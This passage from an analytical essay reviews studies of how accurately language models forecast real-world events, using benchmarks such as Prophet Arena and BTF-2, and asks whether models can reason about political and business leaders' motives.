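In the closest comparison, which used the same summaries and also the same prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.129 and its predecessor, Gemini 3.0 Pro, scored 0.138. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.002 to 0.016, so the newer model probably made better use of the same text. However, changing only the prompt had at least as large an effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.141 with a simple request for a probability and 0.129 with a prompt that included forecasting advice.

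Instructions made an even larger difference in a test on older models. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models summaries of the same 30 news articles for each of 334 Metaculus questions. Brier scores ranged from 0.135 for OpenAI's o3, the best, to 0.274 for GPT-4o mini, the worst. Some of that gap could reflect memory, since o3's training data ended eight months later than GPT-4o mini's. But when Lu asked o3 to write a fictional conversation between two famous forecasters instead of forecasting directly, its score worsened to 0.199. The articles and the model were the same, so accuracy in a fixed-evidence test also depends on how researchers ask the question.

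### Prophet Arena adds the market price

Prophet Arena, the live benchmark behind *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, also gives every model the same sources, but adds current market prices. On 1,367 Kalshi events, GPT-5 scored 0.184, Llama 4 Scout scored 0.219 and the market scored 0.187.

The gap between the two models may mostly reflect how closely they followed the market price. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a forecast near 100%, even when the market was almost certain, while GPT-5's forecasts stayed closer to the market throughout. In a separate experiment on 100 of the events, models given only the market data were, on average, nearly as accurate as models also given the news.

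Besides scoring the forecasts, the researchers had a language model rate the written reasoning from 1 to 5. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both got 3.66 for extracting evidence, but GPT-5 got 4.14 for combining it and Gemini got 3.19. The researchers conclude that once models can find and extract evidence, further gains depend mainly on reasoning. The ratings give this some support, and human raters broadly agreed with them on a sample of 170 forecasts. But a well-argued explanation may not reflect how the model reached its forecast, particularly when the prompt includes the market price.

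The questions are also a poor test of reasoning about leaders or courts. Sport makes up 76% of the events and politics only 7%.

### Errors about motives and promises in BTF-2

BTF-2 comes closer to testing judgment about people. Liptay and colleagues identify strategic reasoning by its failures, using expert forecasters to look for significant errors of judgment that a human expert would be unlikely to make. They don't formally define the term.

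The experts reviewed 130 of the Opus agent's forecasts. These were roughly its worst 5%, plus the 5% on which it did worst compared with FutureSearch's own, more accurate system. The researchers then reran the agent and kept only the 24 errors it made again.

Some of these errors were general forecasting mistakes, such as relying on a historical pattern after the process behind it had been disrupted. In the others, the agent misjudged whether political or business leaders would do what they said, or it missed their main incentives.

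One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers' union would start a new nationwide strike of at least seven days between 15 October and the end of the year. A two-week warning strike had begun on 13 October, too early to count. Partway through its research, the agent decided that this strike had already settled the question, a mistake unrelated to its understanding of the union. It noticed the start date only later.

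The agent then gave a new strike a 72% chance. The union had announced that an indefinite strike would come next, and its president had said there would be "no going back". The agent also read his statement that the union would meet again before deciding, but left it out of its final reasoning. FutureSearch's system gave 30%, noting that talks had made progress on five of seven demands and that the union usually gave the government several weeks after suspending a warning strike. The union suspended the strike on 22 October and signed an agreement in December.

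The other published case was a Brazilian recycling and waste bill that the lower house had repeatedly scheduled but never voted on. The agent gave it a 30% chance of passing by the end of the year. It ran 17 searches, mostly on bill numbers and procedure, and none mentioned the climate or COP30, the United Nations climate summit that Brazil was about to host. FutureSearch's system called the summit a strong reason for the government to act and gave the bill a 70% chance. The house passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened.

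In the Nigerian case, the agent had the relevant evidence but gave it too little weight. The Brazilian error began with the search, because the agent's reasoning did not address why the government would want the bill passed now. This supports the reply to the lookup argument, since considering motives would have led to a better search. But finding the information was not enough, because on a second run the agent came across COP30 and still gave a probability of only 35%.

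These cases illustrate errors about people but don't show how common they are. Liptay and colleagues call such errors the dominant strategic failures but don't say how many of the 24 fall into each group. They also reviewed only forecasts that had gone badly, so the results don't show how often the agent read a leader correctly.

FutureSearch's system forecast without knowing the outcomes, so it is a fairer standard than a reviewer's memory. But hindsight is still a problem, because the researchers used the outcomes to choose which disagreements to review. If a union in that position does strike 72% of the time, the agent's forecast was right and the other system did better by luck.

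### What the more accurate system emphasised

FutureSearch's system scored 0.119 on 1,367 of the questions, compared with 0.130 for the Opus agent. Not all of that improvement comes from better reasoning about each case. Liptay and colleagues list other methods, including averaging several runs, recalibration and using forecasts on related questions. A plain average of four ordinary agent runs scored 0.125, which achieved nearly half of the improvement.

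To see what else differed, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro rank ten habits of good human forecasters by how prominent they were in each written explanation. The table shows how often some of these habits ranked in the top three.

| Habit | FutureSearch's system | Opus agent |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 38% | 94% |
| Considering institutions' norms and procedures | 63% | 51% |
| Knowing the powerful people involved | 43% | 34% |
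| Asking why the forecast might be wrong | 38% | 10% |
| Considering other perspectives | 20% | 5% |

The better system seems to focus more on people and institutions, but this may only reflect how the ranking works. The ranking picks exactly three top habits for each explanation, so if searching appears there less often, other habits must appear more often. If the places no longer taken by searching were divided among the other nine habits in proportion to how often Opus featured them, norms and procedures would appear in the top three 65% of the time and powerful people 43% of the time, almost exactly the actual figures.

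The same calculation predicts only 12% for asking why the forecast might be wrong, but the actual figure is 38%, so greater awareness of possible mistakes is the clearer difference. That difference may come partly from the fixed structure of the system's explanations, and FutureSearch says it doesn't know whether the habit causes the better accuracy.

### Accuracy on questions about a few people's choices

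If models are good at predicting people, they should do well on questions that depend on a few people's decisions, compared with questions about scheduled statistics or trends. No study appears to have sorted its questions this way and tested models without search or market prices. The available studies break down their results by subject.

Lu found that 11 of the 12 models did better on politics than on economics, with an average difference of 0.026 across all the models. But some of the politics questions were about trends, such as whether a candidate's approval rating would pass a threshold, and some of the economics questions can depend on a few directors, such as whether a company would file for bankruptcy. All the models also had news articles, which could have quoted predictions or odds.

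FABENCH's categories have the same problem, because its economics questions include both central banks' decisions and growth figures. More than half of BTF-2's questions concern regulators, governments, diplomacy or courts, but its main results pool all subjects. The models in BTF-2 also always had research to read.

The closest result without search or prices comes from the earlier test with news snippets, in which the four models were right on 85% of the geopolitics questions before they saw any news. A forecaster who always answered no might have done as well, because wars and treaties rarely happen by a given deadline.

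Any comparison between types of question has to account for how well a simple forecast would score on each. Suppose courts grant 10% of the requests in one set of questions, and half of the events in a set about statistics happen. Forecasting 10% for every court question would give a Brier score of 0.09, and forecasting 50% for every statistics question would give 0.25. A model that scored 0.08 and 0.20 would look much better at predicting courts, but it would have improved on the simple forecast by only 0.01 on the court questions and by 0.05 on the statistics questions.

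### Evidence that would show skill at modelling people

To credit a model with understanding people, researchers would have to sort the questions by whether the outcome depends on a few people's decisions before scoring any forecasts. They would then have the models forecast from the same documents, with quoted odds and any information from after the forecast date removed.

They would also have to beat simple rules, such as "nothing will change" or "leaders will do what they announce". The Opus agent's forecast of a Nigerian strike largely followed the second rule. A model with real insight would give higher probabilities to the announced plans that leaders carry out than to the ones they abandon.

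Changing the evidence about motives would be a more direct test. In the Brazilian case, researchers could edit the documents so that another country hosts the climate summit. A model that reasons about incentives should then lower its forecast, but it should not change its forecast if researchers edit only the bill's number. The experiments with invented articles, described earlier, show that models react strongly to reported events, but not whether they react sensibly to a change in someone's motives.

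Some of this evidence exists. BTF-2 includes stored documents and a comparison of models given the same summaries, and its expert reviews identify some errors about motives. Elsewhere, blends with market prices suggest that one system's forecasts added something to the crowd's, but they don't show whether it was insight into people. Nobody appears to have compared models with simple rules about leaders' behaviour or systematically changed the evidence about leaders' motives.

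Researchers could begin by separating the BTF-2 questions that depend on a few people's decisions from the rest, because FutureSearch has published the questions with research pages and outcomes. They could detect only fairly large effects. Gemini 3.1 Pro's advantage of 0.009 over its predecessor has a 95% interval of about ±0.007 on all 1,417 questions. If half of the questions depended on a few people's decisions, the interval for the difference in advantage between the two halves would be about ±0.014. An advantage of 0.018 on those questions and none on the rest could probably be detected, but advantages of 0.012 on one half and 0.006 on the other could not.
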